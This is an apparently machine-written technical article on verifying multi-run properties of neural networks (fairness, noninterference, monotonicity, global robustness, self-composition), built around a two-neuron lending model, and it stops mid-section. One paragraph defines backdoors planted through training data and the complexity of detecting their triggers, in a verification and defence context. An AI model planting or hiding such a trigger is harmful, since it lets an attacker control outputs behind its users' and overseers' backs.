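# Hyperproperties of neural networks: fairness, noninterference and monotonicity

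## Properties of one run and properties of several runs

A hyperproperty is a requirement on a computer system that relates several of its runs to one another. A run is one execution; for a neural network that always gives the same output for the same input, it is one input and its output. Many requirements apply to each run separately. For example, an aircraft controller must never command too steep a turn, and a single bad command proves it faulty. Fairness relates at least two runs. If a lender's model refuses an applicant, evidence of discrimination would come from comparing that refusal with the model's answer for the same applicant with another sex or ethnicity, since the refusal alone is no evidence. Secrecy and monotonicity also relate several runs. Secrecy requires that a secret input not influence a public output, and monotonicity requires that raising a chosen input, such as income,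 never lower the score.

The idea comes from computer security and long predates its use on neural networks. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined one group of users as not interfering with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group sees. Their test deletes the first group's commands from the input history and checks that the second group's outputs stay the same, so it compares two runs. Terauchi and Aiken (2005), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, identified the requirements that two finite runs can refute, and showed that a checker for single runs can handle them if one first appends a renamed copy of the program to the original. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, named the general class and gave it a theory. Their enlarged version with proofs, *Hyperproperties* (2009), appeared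 in the *Journal of Computer Security* in 2010.

### A lending model with two neurons

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a neuron outputs 0 if its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Both cases are linear, so the whole network is linear once the case at each neuron is fixed. Because there are only finitely many combinations of cases, a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces.

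Two neurons are enough to show the trouble with fairness. Let x be an applicant's income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let s be a protected attribute, meaning an input such as sex or ethnicity that should not affect the decision; s is either 0 or 1. The score is

f(x, s) = ReLU(2x − s) + ReLU(x + s − 1),

and the lender approves the loan when f is at least 1. Take an applicant with x = 0.6 and s = 0. The first neuron gives 1.2, the second has the sum −0.4 and so gives 0, and the score of 1.2 means approval. Now change s to 1 and leave the income alone. The neurons give 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.8, and the lender refuses.

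Neither decision looks wrong by itself, because a lender could reasonably refuse or approve everyone with an income of 0.6. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the decision depended on s. Two inputs whose outputs together break a requirement are called a violating pair.

Every income from 0.5 up to (but not including) two thirds yields a violating pair like this one. With s = 0 the score is 2x, so approval starts at an income of 0.5. With s = 1 the score is x up to an income of 0.5 and 3x − 1 above it, so approval starts at two thirds. At all other incomes both groups get the same decision, so an auditor who compared the groups only at incomes of 0.4 and 0.9 would find no violation.

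### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the set T of all its runs. They call a run a trace and define it as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A trace property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it when T ⊆ P. One of their examples is the policy that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. One applies such a policy to each run "in isolation" (*A Temporal Logic of Security*, 2013). For the lending model, "the score never exceeds 2" is a trace property.

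A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of runs. Each member of H is a complete system that the policy allows, and a system with set of runs T satisfies the hyperproperty when T ∈ H. Every trace property P can be expressed as a hyperproperty, because exactly the same systems satisfy P and the set of all subsets of P.

Any condition on a set of runs counts as a hyperproperty. One example is "the mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second", which allows a slow run if enough of the others are fast. Because the definition is so broad, knowing that a condition is a hyperproperty is little help in deciding how to check it. The number of runs needed to prove a violation is what matters in practice.

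In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) define a feed-forward network's trace as the list of values entering and leaving each layer, and point out that the input determines all of them. For these networks, "for all runs" therefore means the same as "for all inputs".

### Why noninterference is not a trace property

A system that satisfies a trace property still satisfies it after some of its runs are deleted. If every run in T belongs to P, then so does every run in a subset T′ of T. So if deleting runs can make a system violate a policy, that policy is not a trace property.

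Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that holds a secret bit h and arbitrarily chooses whether to output 0, 1 or h. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If each run is written as a pair (secret, output), the system has four runs: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Both outputs are possible whichever value the secret has, so the system satisfies the policy. Deleting (0,1) and (1,0) leaves a system that always outputs h, which reveals the secret completely. Because deleting runs can break the policy, the policy is not a trace property.

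(The policy is also weaker than it looks. If the system makes its three-way choice with equal odds, the output matches the secret two times in three, and an observer learns something from it. The policy only concerns which outputs are possible.)

A stricter reading of noninterference, which Clarkson and Schneider call observational determinism, requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. The four-run system has no public inputs, so its runs (0,0) and (0,1) agree on them trivially, yet their outputs differ. The system therefore violates observational determinism, even though it satisfies the possible-outputs reading.

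The deletion argument does not work for the two-run reading, because if every pair of runs in T agrees, every pair left after a deletion agrees too. The two-run reading is still not a trace property, but showing this requires combining runs from different systems. Consider the system that always outputs 0, with runs (0,0) and (1,0), and the system that always outputs 1, with runs (0,1) and (1,1). Neither leaks anything. If some set P of acceptable runs captured the requirement, P would have to contain all four runs. But then P would also admit the system with runs (0,0) and (1,1), which prints the secret, so no such P exists.

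The same argument applies to lending. A model that approves everybody treats both values of s alike, and so does a model that refuses everybody. Any decision about any applicant could therefore come from an even-handed model, so an auditor who judges decisions one at a time has no grounds to object to any of them.

For a deterministic network, the two readings of noninterference are equivalent. Each input has exactly one output, so the set of possible outputs for given public inputs is independent of the secret exactly when any two secrets lead to the same output. The two-run reading is therefore the natural one for neural networks.

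### Two runs as evidence

A program violates a safety property when it does a "bad thing" that can be observed in finite time and that nothing later can repair. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to hyperproperties by letting the bad thing be a finite set of finite runs. Any system that exhibits those runs violates the hyperproperty, whatever other runs it has. A k-safety hyperproperty is one whose bad thing never takes more than k runs, so ordinary safety is the case k = 1. Two finite runs are enough to show any violation of a 2-safety hyperproperty.

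(Authors count slightly differently here. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, who class noninterference as 2-safety, describe k-safety as needing at least k runs to refute. On Clarkson and Schneider's count of at most k, every ordinary safety property is 2-safety too.)

In the lending model, the runs (0.6, 0) with score 1.2 and (0.6, 1) with score 0.8 are together enough to prove a violation. No further runs can change that, even if s makes no difference for a million other applicants.

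For some requirements, showing a violation takes more than two runs. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, any k − 1 of which are useless, and can output a share during a run. The requirement that the system never output all k shares across all its runs is k-safety, and if each run outputs only one share, k − 1 runs cannot show a violation. If the requirement must hold for every k at once, a finite set of runs can still show any violation, but the requirement is not k-safety for any single k. No finite set of runs can show that a system violates a limit on mean response time, because adding enough fast runs would bring the average back under the limit.

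Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can turn any k-safety requirement on a system into an ordinary safety requirement on k copies of the system running side by side, a construction called self-composition. Fairness, monotonicity and noninterference for deterministic networks are all 2-safety requirements, so two copies are enough.

### Local and global robustness

Much of the existing work on neural network verification concerns local robustness, which requires all inputs within some small distance ε of a given input x to get the same class as x. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains why this is a property of single runs, even though its formula mentions two inputs, x and a neighbour x′. Because x is fixed, one can run the network on it beforehand and note the class, and a single run on x′ then shows whether x′ is a counterexample.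 The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs.

Global robustness has no fixed reference input, and both inputs range over the whole domain. The class of x′ alone cannot show a violation, because there is no fixed class to compare it with. A counterexample must be a pair of close inputs that the network classifies differently.

Taken literally, though, this version of global robustness is useless because, as Boetius and Leue observe, it forces the network to give every input the same class. Any two inputs are connected by a series of steps shorter than ε, and the class may not change at any step. In the lending model with s = 0, for example, approval begins at an income of 0.5, so applicants at 0.499 and 0.5 get different decisions and violate the property for any ε of 0.001 or more. For any smaller ε, a pair closer to the boundary violates it.

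One repair is to limit the change in the score instead of forbidding a change of class. The lending model passes that test for a fixed s, because its steepest linear piece has slope 3, so two incomes that differ by ε give scores that differ by at most 3ε. Another repair, from Athavale and colleagues, compares only pairs in which the network is highly confident about at least one input. The class must then stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of a confidently classified input, but it may change near the boundary as long as the network's confidence there is low.

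Fairness does not have this problem if the two applicants must have exactly the same income, because s takes discrete values and a model that ignores s satisfies the requirement without being constant. If the incomes may also differ slightly, the boundary problem returns.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

Testing can find a violating pair but cannot show that none exists, since even the lending model has infinitely many possible incomes. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a requirement holds for every input in a region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of the task. The verifier takes a network, a precondition on the inputs, a postcondition on the outputs and a time limit. It returns a verdict that the property holds, a counterexample, or no answer. The competition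 awards 10 points for a correct verdict, whether or not the property holds, and none for "unknown" or a timeout. It deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict.

That heavy penalty protects soundness, which means that a verifier never certifies a false property. A verifier can be sound without being complete, that is, without always settling the question given enough time. For example, the lending score never exceeds 2, but a quick verifier that bounds each neuron separately can't prove it. With x and s anywhere between 0 and 1, the first neuron gives at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the verifier can only show that the score is at most 3 and has to answer "unknown". This bound is too loose because the first neuron reaches its maximum when s = 0 and the second when s = 1, and no applicant has both values. If the verifier treats the two values of s as separate cases, the same arithmetic gives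 a bound of 2 in each, which proves the claim. A verifier that keeps splitting into cases until it knows whether each neuron is active, and then solves each linear piece exactly, is complete for ReLU networks. However, the number of pieces can be enormous, so even a complete verifier sometimes fails to return an answer within a time limit.

Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. In the lending model, an applicant with s = 1 and an income of exactly two thirds has a score of exactly 1, but a computer cannot store two thirds exactly in binary, so the computed score may fall on either side of the threshold. The 2026 competition tightened its rules on this point, and a counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run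 the network in their reference software. If the outputs miss by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points but its counterexample cannot refute the proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results extremely close to a boundary can still change with the details of execution.

A more basic difficulty with these tools was that users could not express requirements on pairs, because the competition's old specification format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no way to apply one network to several inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows this, and every benchmark in that year's main track had a version in the new format.

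### For all, and there exists

The definitions of fairness, monotonicity and noninterference for deterministic networks all begin "for all inputs x and all inputs x′". A statement whose only quantifiers are "for all" is simple to refute in principle, because one counterexample is enough. For these three properties, a counterexample is a pair of inputs, and checking it takes two runs of the network. Refutation is no longer this simple when a formula switches between "for all" and "there exists", which logicians call quantifier alternation.

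Generalized noninterference, a version of noninterference for systems that make arbitrary choices, is the standard example. For every two runs there must exist a third that has the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. The four-run system from earlier satisfies this requirement. Given (0,0) and (1,1), the third run has to be (0,1), which the system has. Without (0,1), the requirement fails. But observing only (0,0) and (1,1) doesn't refute it, because the system might still contain (0,1). Refuting it requires showing that the system has no suitable third run. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) likewise distinguishes the two-run form of noninterference, which needs only "for all", from generalized noninterference, which needs "for all" followed by "there exists".

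Alternation also appears in questions about deterministic networks. A backdoor is a hidden flaw, typically planted through the training data, that lets an attacker control the output with a trigger pattern. A network has a backdoor if there exists a trigger such that, for all inputs, adding the trigger produces the output the attacker wants. Checking one candidate trigger is already a full verification problem, because it requires proving something about every input, and detecting a backdoor also requires searching over triggers. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) finds that detecting triggers built from a finite set of values is in a harder complexity class than verifying properties of single runs, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, while noninterference, monotonicity and a form of fairness are in the same class as single-run verification.

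## Writing fairness, noninterference and monotonicity as formulas

For a deterministic network f, most of these requirements have the same form:

∀x, x′ ∈ X: R(x, x′) → S(f(x), f(x′)).

The symbol ∀ means "for all", X is the set of allowed inputs, and the arrow means "if ... then". The premise R selects the pairs of inputs to compare, and the conclusion S states how their outputs must be related. A pair that fails R places no demand on the network. (For a system that acts over time, f(x) would be a whole sequence of outputs, which calls for a temporal logic.)

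Many errors in these formulas are errors in R. If R selects too many pairs, the formula may rule out every useful network, and if R selects too few, an unfair network can pass.

### Noninterference and exact individual fairness

Suppose some of the network's inputs are public and the rest are secret. Wurm writes x_P for the public part of an input x and defines noninterference as

∀x, x′: x_P = x′_P → f(x) = f(x′).

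This formula expresses noninterference as a condition on pairs of runs. If no input is public, every pair satisfies the premise, so f must be constant. If we read "public" as "trusted" and "secret" as "untrusted", the same formula expresses the requirement that untrusted inputs not affect trusted outputs.

For exact individual fairness, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, split each input into the protected attributes s and all the other attributes x. They require

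∀x, ∀s₁, s₂: f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂).

This is the noninterference formula with "protected" in place of "secret". If the other attributes count as public, the pairs of inputs with equal public parts are exactly those of the form (x, s₁), (x, s₂). A verifier for noninterference can therefore check exact individual fairness without modification.

Boetius and Leue write this requirement with one run for each value of the protected attribute and require all runs to produce the same class. Two runs are enough, because if every pair of values leads to the same class, all of them do. Boetius and Leue consider the criterion too simple for real use, since a network that never receives the protected attribute satisfies it automatically.

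If f returns the lender's decision, the lending model violates the formula only at incomes from 0.5 up to two thirds. If f returns the score, the model violates it at every income strictly between 0 and 1, because the scores for s = 0 and s = 1 are equal only at the two ends. Wurm makes a related argument that exact noninterference is the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the specification, typically by a margin far too small to matter. Wurm argues that practitioners instead want a limit on how much the output depends on the secret.

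The set X can also include inputs that no real person could have. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that queries commonly let a yes-or-no input take any value between 0 and 1, because handling the two cases separately takes much more computation. For example, a model that adds |s − 0.5| to every applicant's score treats s = 0 and s = 1 identically, so it's fair to every real applicant. But a verifier that allows s = 0.5 will report a violation, even though no applicant can have that value.

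### Tolerances and distances between people

Exact individual fairness places no demand on a man and a woman whose incomes differ by a cent. Athavale and colleagues give a version with a tolerance ε on the other attributes:

∀(x, s), (x′, s′): ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ∧ s ≠ s′ → class(f(x, s)) = class(f(x′, s′)).

The bars ‖·‖ denote a distance and ∧ means "and". For a categorical attribute such as type of employment, the distance is 0 if the values match and 1 otherwise. The tolerance is 0.5, so the values have to match.

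With several protected attributes, "s ≠ s′" can mean that all of them differ or that at least one does. When Athavale and colleagues later add confidence to the formula, they require all of them to differ, which can miss discrimination. Suppose a model approves an applicant exactly when two binary attributes, say sex and ethnicity coded as 0 or 1, have different values. The model passes because changing both attributes at once never alters the decision, even though changing either one alone always does. This problem can't arise in the fairness experiments Athavale and colleagues report, which use one protected attribute at a time, but a general formula should require only that at least one protected attribute differ.

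A fixed tolerance treats all pairs within ε alike and ignores all pairs beyond it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, let the permitted difference in treatment grow with the difference between the people. Their classifier M is randomised: it assigns each person x a probability distribution Mx over outcomes. They require

∀x, y: D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different two people are for the task at hand and D measures how different two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the differences in probability. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, it is simply the difference between the two approval probabilities. So if d(x, y) = 0.1 and the lender approves x with probability 0.8, it must approve y with a probability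 between 0.7 and 0.9.

This formula has no premise, and its conclusion depends on the inputs as well as the outputs. Exact individual fairness is the special case where d is 0 for two people who differ at most in protected attributes and 1 for all other pairs. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the condition then constrains only the first kind of pair.

Without randomisation, a lender approves each person with probability 0 or 1, so D is 1 whenever two decisions differ. Any two people at a distance below 1 must then get the same decision, and most of the gradation in d is lost. One can instead apply the condition to a deterministic network's scores, as Boetius and Leue do when they require ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for a chosen constant K. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by adding a small constant τ to the permitted difference.

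Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier that treats everyone identically always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. They therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition, where the organisation making the decisions chooses the loss function. For a finite set of people, this is a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently.

### Counterfactual fairness

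Changing s and leaving the income alone may not describe what would have happened to a person of another sex or ethnicity, because discrimination may have affected the income too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the person they would have been. This takes a causal model, which consists of unobserved background factors U, observed attributes V, and a set F of equations that compute each observed attribute from its causes. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other observed attributes and Ŷ for the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

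P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all x and a, every outcome y and every value a′ that A can take. The subscript A←a′ means that one fixes A at a′ and recomputes everything that depends on it. Both sides start from the same actual person, with attributes x and a. To work out the right-hand side, one infers the likely values of U from that person's data, sets A to a′, and then recomputes the other attributes and the prediction.

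Suppose that in the lending example income is x = u − 0.2s, where u is an unobserved earning capacity and being in group s = 1 lowers income by 0.2. An applicant with s = 1 and an income of 0.5 must have u = 0.7, and would have earned 0.7 with s = 0. Counterfactual fairness therefore compares (0.5, 1) with (0.7, 0). A lender that approves everyone with an income of at least 0.6 satisfies exact individual fairness but approves only the second of these. If the lender instead requires x + 0.2s to be at least 0.6, the decision is counterfactually fair, because x + 0.2s equals u. But this lender approves an income of 0.5 when s = 1 and refuses it when s = 0, which violates exact individual fairness.

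So neither property implies the other, and a verifier that checks exact fairness can reject the correction that counterfactual fairness requires. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example. In it, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges that race, but in a linear model, regressing on both colour and race amounts to pricing by aggressiveness.

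The definition compares probabilities, but it reduces to a condition on pairs when the network is deterministic and uses only observed attributes. The left-hand side then gives probability 1 to the output the person actually received. The right-hand side must do the same, so every version of the person with positive probability under the causal model must also receive that output. The causal model thus determines which pairs satisfy the premise R.

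The formula Wurm calls counterfactual fairness has no causal model. It flips the protected input and keeps all the others fixed, which is exact individual fairness for an attribute with two values. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that such a flip makes counterfactual and individual fairness indistinguishable, and that gender influences an applicant's other features.

The causal model is also the weak point. Kusner and colleagues call specifying F a strong assumption, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that one must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes a world close to ours. In the lending example, suppose the true penalty is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The corrected lender then approves an applicant with s = 1 and an income of 0.45, but would have refused the same person if s had been 0 and their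 income therefore 0.55. Running the network cannot reveal which penalty is right.

Another objection is that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, the older requirement that all groups receive each outcome at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) likens the two. A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if it depends only on background factors that are statistically independent of the protected attribute, because its predictions then have the same distribution in every group. But demographic parity concerns rates in a population, so a single pair of applicants cannot show that it is violated.

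### Monotonicity and the inputs left free

Regulators impose monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, according to Wurm: a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. To require that output j never fall when input i rises, one writes

∀x, x′: x_i ≤ x′_i ∧ (x_k = x′_k for every k ≠ i) → f_j(x) ≤ f_j(x′).

The second part of the premise holds the other inputs fixed, and it is easy to forget. Boetius and Leue's printed example, which asks for an output that never *increases*, has only the first part:

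∀x, x′: x_i ≤ x′_i → f_j(x′) ≤ f_j(x).

If two inputs a and b have the same value of input i, then a_i ≤ b_i, so the formula gives f_j(b) ≤ f_j(a), whatever their other values are. Since b_i ≤ a_i also holds, the formula gives f_j(a) ≤ f_j(b) as well. The two outputs are therefore equal, so output j depends only on input i. A credit score that satisfied the formula for income would have to ignore debts, repayment history and every other input.

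The same omission in the non-decreasing version would make the lending model fail the check, even though its score rises with income for each value of s, with slopes between 1 and 3. The applicants (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) have equal incomes but scores of 1.2 and 0.8, so a verifier would report them as a violation of monotonicity.

The same error appears in the small network that Boetius and Leue describe for generating the verifier's input pairs, so it is more than a misprint in the formula. The network takes two complete input vectors, puts the smaller value of input i in the first and the larger in the second, and passes the remaining values through unchanged, so they can differ between the two. A correct generator takes two values for input i and one shared copy of the other inputs. This also reduces the number of variables for the verifier from 2n to n + 1 for a network with n inputs.

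Wurm's definition does hold the other inputs fixed. But a remark in the same paper relates it to a more general rule, in which the output at x′ is at least the output at x whenever Ax ≤ Ax′. The remark describes ordinary monotonicity as the case where the matrix A selects a single coordinate. Read literally, this again lets the other inputs vary. To fix them, A also needs two rows for every other input k, one for x_k and one for −x_k, because the two inequalities together give x_k = x′_k.

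### Why naive global robustness allows only one class

The simplest formula for global robustness is

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

This version forces all inputs into the same class, because the class cannot change at any step along a chain of close inputs. Such a chain links inputs a and b whenever X contains the straight line between them, since dividing the line into n equal steps makes each step short enough if n is at least ‖b − a‖/ε. X contains every such line when it only restricts each input coordinate to an interval.

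If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel, a chain of ten steps of at most 0.1 connects any two images. A classifier that satisfied the formula with ε = 0.1 would therefore assign a stop sign and a blank wall to the same class.

On a connected domain of another shape, the inputs reachable from a by steps of at most ε fill the whole domain. Any input within ε of a reachable input is itself reachable, so the reachable region has no boundary inside the domain. The same argument applies to the fairness formula with a tolerance, except that each step also switches s. If the chain would end on the wrong value of s, one adds a step that changes s alone.

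When some inputs are categorical, small steps can't change their categories, so the formula forces one class for each combination of categories instead of one class for all inputs. Athavale and colleagues report that two earlier verification methods rely on partitioning the inputs this way, and that this restricts them to fairness, since robustness normally has to allow for classes that differ because of continuous inputs alone.

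Boetius and Leue's version of the repair that limits score changes requires inputs within δ of each other to have scores within ε of each other. A chain of n steps then permits a total change of nε, so distant inputs may have very different scores. However, the formula no longer constrains the class directly, and rescaling the scores can be enough to satisfy it. Dividing all the scores by a million leaves every class unchanged and satisfies the formula for almost any ε. The bound therefore means little unless one compares it with the gap between the top two scores.

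Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead add a class ⊥ for inputs on which the network declines to answer. Two inputs within ε of each other must have the same class unless at least one gets ⊥. Any chain between two real classes must therefore include at least one input that gets ⊥.

They build such a network from an ordinary one by bounding how fast each score can change. Let K_i be an upper bound on the slope of score y_i, and let j be the class with the highest score. If the input moves by at most r, then y_j can fall by at most K_j·r and any other score y_i can rise by at most K_i·r. The new network therefore outputs j only if y_j exceeds y_i + (K_i + K_j)r for every other class i, and otherwise outputs ⊥. Setting r = ε/2 guarantees global robustness for ε. If two inputs within ε of each other both receive classes other than ⊥, their midpoint lies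 within ε/2 of each, so the original network must give the midpoint the same class as both inputs, and the two classes are therefore equal.

In the lending model, suppose the score for refusal is constant at the threshold of 1 and the slope bound is 3. For ε = 0.02 the required lead is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. With s = 0 the score is 2x, so the lender approves above an income of 0.515, refuses below 0.485 and declines to answer in between. That strip is 0.03 wide, although 0.02 would be enough, because the actual slope for s = 0 is only 2. Rescaling the scores changes nothing, since the slope bounds scale with them. The drawback is that some cases go unanswered, and a network that always answers ⊥ satisfies the formula. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues' network gave a correct and certified answer for 63% of test images at a radius of 1.58, which they report as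 better than any earlier method.

The confidence-based repair from Athavale and colleagues needs no extra class. It adds conf(f(x)) > κ to the premise, where conf is the network's highest class probability, computed from its scores, and κ is a threshold. Because the formula covers each pair in both orders, a pair violates it if the classes differ and either input has confidence above κ. To check the formula, Athavale and colleagues have to approximate the function that turns scores into probabilities. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts the definition to discrete inputs.

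*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) argues that this formula is still too strict. If the network assigns one input to class 3 with high confidence and a close neighbour to class 1 with low confidence, the earlier formula counts that as a violation, even though the low confidence marks the neighbour's class as doubtful. The newer one requires equal classes only when *both* inputs have high confidence. This is Leino and colleagues' definition with low confidence in place of ⊥. The earlier formula protects more, because it prevents any small change to a confidently classified input from altering its class. The newer one lets an attacker alter the class as long as the confidence drops too, which is enough protection only if someone acts on the drop.

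A network that is never confident satisfies both formulas vacuously. Shrinking all the scores, as before, can produce such a network, because it pushes the probabilities towards equality without changing any class. But with two classes and κ = 0.5, the threshold exempts only exact ties, because the larger probability is always at least 0.5, and the chain argument applies again.

### Who decides which people are alike

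Every fairness formula contains a judgement about which people deserve the same treatment. Exact individual fairness allows decisions to differ whenever two people differ in any unprotected attribute, including postcode where postcodes track ethnicity. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this notion of similarity too permissive for that reason. In the Lipschitz condition, the judgement lies in the choice of d, and in counterfactual fairness it lies in the choice of causal model.

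The choice of d can largely determine whether a classifier counts as fair. If d is 1 for every two distinct people, all classifiers pass under total variation, and if d is 0 for every pair, only constant ones do. A less extreme measure that places residents of different neighbourhoods far apart permits a bank to refuse a whole neighbourhood, a practice known as redlining. Dwork and colleagues can claim that their condition prevents redlining only because they assume a measure that puts equally creditworthy people close together.

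Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, because they did not want the organisation making the decisions to choose it. They wanted the measure to be public and open to continual revision. The organisation could then use any classifier consistent with it. This division of labour is sensible, but it assumes that someone can supply the measure, and Dwork and colleagues called justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) accepts the aim of imposing a measure from outside but asks how anyone could come up with one.

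Similarity is hard to define partly because it depends on the task. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ in most attributes but may have a similar risk of stroke. For hiring, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) raises the question of how far an applicant with a bachelor's degree and a year of experience is from one with a master's degree and the same experience, and whether a third applicant is closer. An employer needs a numerical distance for every such comparison before the formula means anything. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes learning the measure from observed data without further context as an ill-posed problem, so data on past decisions alone won't supply these distances.

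Dwork and colleagues suggested instead that a panel of experts judge selected pairs, and asked how few judgments would be enough to approximate the whole measure. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* also considers expert scores for a small sample of pairs, but points out that no method based on such a sample can guarantee the Lipschitz condition for all pairs. A proof about the network would then hold for the measure reconstructed from the experts' judgments, which may be wrong about people the panel never compared.

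One can also test a proposed similarity measure against public opinion. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) designs such an experiment for tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. Crowdworkers see pairs of people whom the measure rates as highly similar, along with their outcomes, and judge whether the outcomes are fair. If they call different outcomes fair or identical outcomes unfair, that counts against the measure. Comparing measures with and without race indicates whether race belongs in the measure. The experiment tests whether a measure matches the respondents' sense of fairness, but the respondents may share the prejudices that the measure is supposed to exclude.

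A good measure may also need facts that the network never receives, such as an applicant's actual ability to repay. Dwork and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an auditor can then judge a classifier using information the classifier doesn't have. To verify such a property, the formula needs variables for these hidden facts as well as for the network's inputs, and it must specify which combinations of the two can occur.

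## Self-composition: checking two runs as one network

Self-composition lets a verifier built for single runs check a formula about pairs of runs, because two runs of the original system can be treated as one run of two copies side by side.

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk introduced the term "self-composition" in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004) for a way of checking that programs do not leak secret data. For example, a program might add 1 to a public variable l if a secret variable h is positive. The composed program runs this instruction, then runs it again on fresh variables l′ and h′. The original program is secure exactly when l and l′ always end up equal if they start equal, whatever h and h′ are. Here, starting from l = l′ = 0 with h = 1 and h′ = 0, they end at 1 and 0. A single run of the composed program exposes the leak, so any tool that checks a condition at the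 end of a program can find it.

Terauchi and Aiken reported a year later that this often fails in practice. A checker that works through the first copy and then the second has to summarise everything the first copy computed before it can compare the results. They therefore duplicated only the parts of a program that a simpler analysis could not show to be independent of the secret.

A feed-forward network has no loops and always finishes, which makes self-composition easier. Both copies also use the same weights, so only the neuron values have to be duplicated. But the first layer usually mixes the protected attribute into every neuron, so the copies can share few of these values, which makes the check harder.

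### The lending model as a product network

The larger network is called a product network. For the lending model, f(x, s) = ReLU(2x − s) + ReLU(x + s − 1), one builds it by making two copies, giving both the same income x, and setting s = 0 in the first and s′ = 1 in the second. One then adds an output that measures the violation, here the gap between the two scores:

g(x) = f(x, 0) − f(x, 1) = ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x).

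The two copies have four inputs between them, but the links leave only x free. For incomes between 0 and 1, the first ReLU equals 2x, the second is always 0 and the last equals x. Only ReLU(2x − 1) switches between its two cases, so

g(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This is x up to an income of 0.5 and 1 − x above it. The largest gap is therefore 0.5, at an income of 0.5, where the scores are 1 and 0.5. "Does s ever change the score by more than 0.5?" has become "does the output of this one-input network ever exceed 0.5?", and the answer is no. (The gap here is never negative. Otherwise one would use its absolute value, which takes two more neurons because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).)

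If the lender cares about decisions instead of scores, the product network needs a different output, such as

v(x) = min(f(x, 0) − 1, 1 − f(x, 1)).

This is positive when the first copy approves and the second refuses, each with some margin. Its maximum is 0.2, at an income of 0.6, where the scores are 1.2 and 0.8. That applicant is therefore the clearest case of unequal decisions, even though the score gap is larger at an income of 0.5. A second output with the copies swapped would cover the opposite case, in which only the applicant with s = 1 gets the loan.

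The output v is 0 both at an income of 0.5, where the decisions differ, and at two thirds, where both applicants get the loan. A verifier that only tests whether v is at most 0 would miss the violation at 0.5, although it would still find the violations at incomes just above 0.5.

The copies also have to stay linked inside the verifier. If it bounds each copy separately, it finds that f(x, 0) is at most 2 and f(x, 1) at least 0, and concludes only that the gap is at most 2. That is four times the true maximum, because the calculation in effect allows the two applicants to have different incomes. (Methods that bound the difference between the copies directly avoid much of this loss.)

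### Generating the pairs and scoring the outputs

The links in the lending model are simple enough to set up by hand. Boetius and Leue give a general method that uses two auxiliary networks, one placed before the copies and one after.

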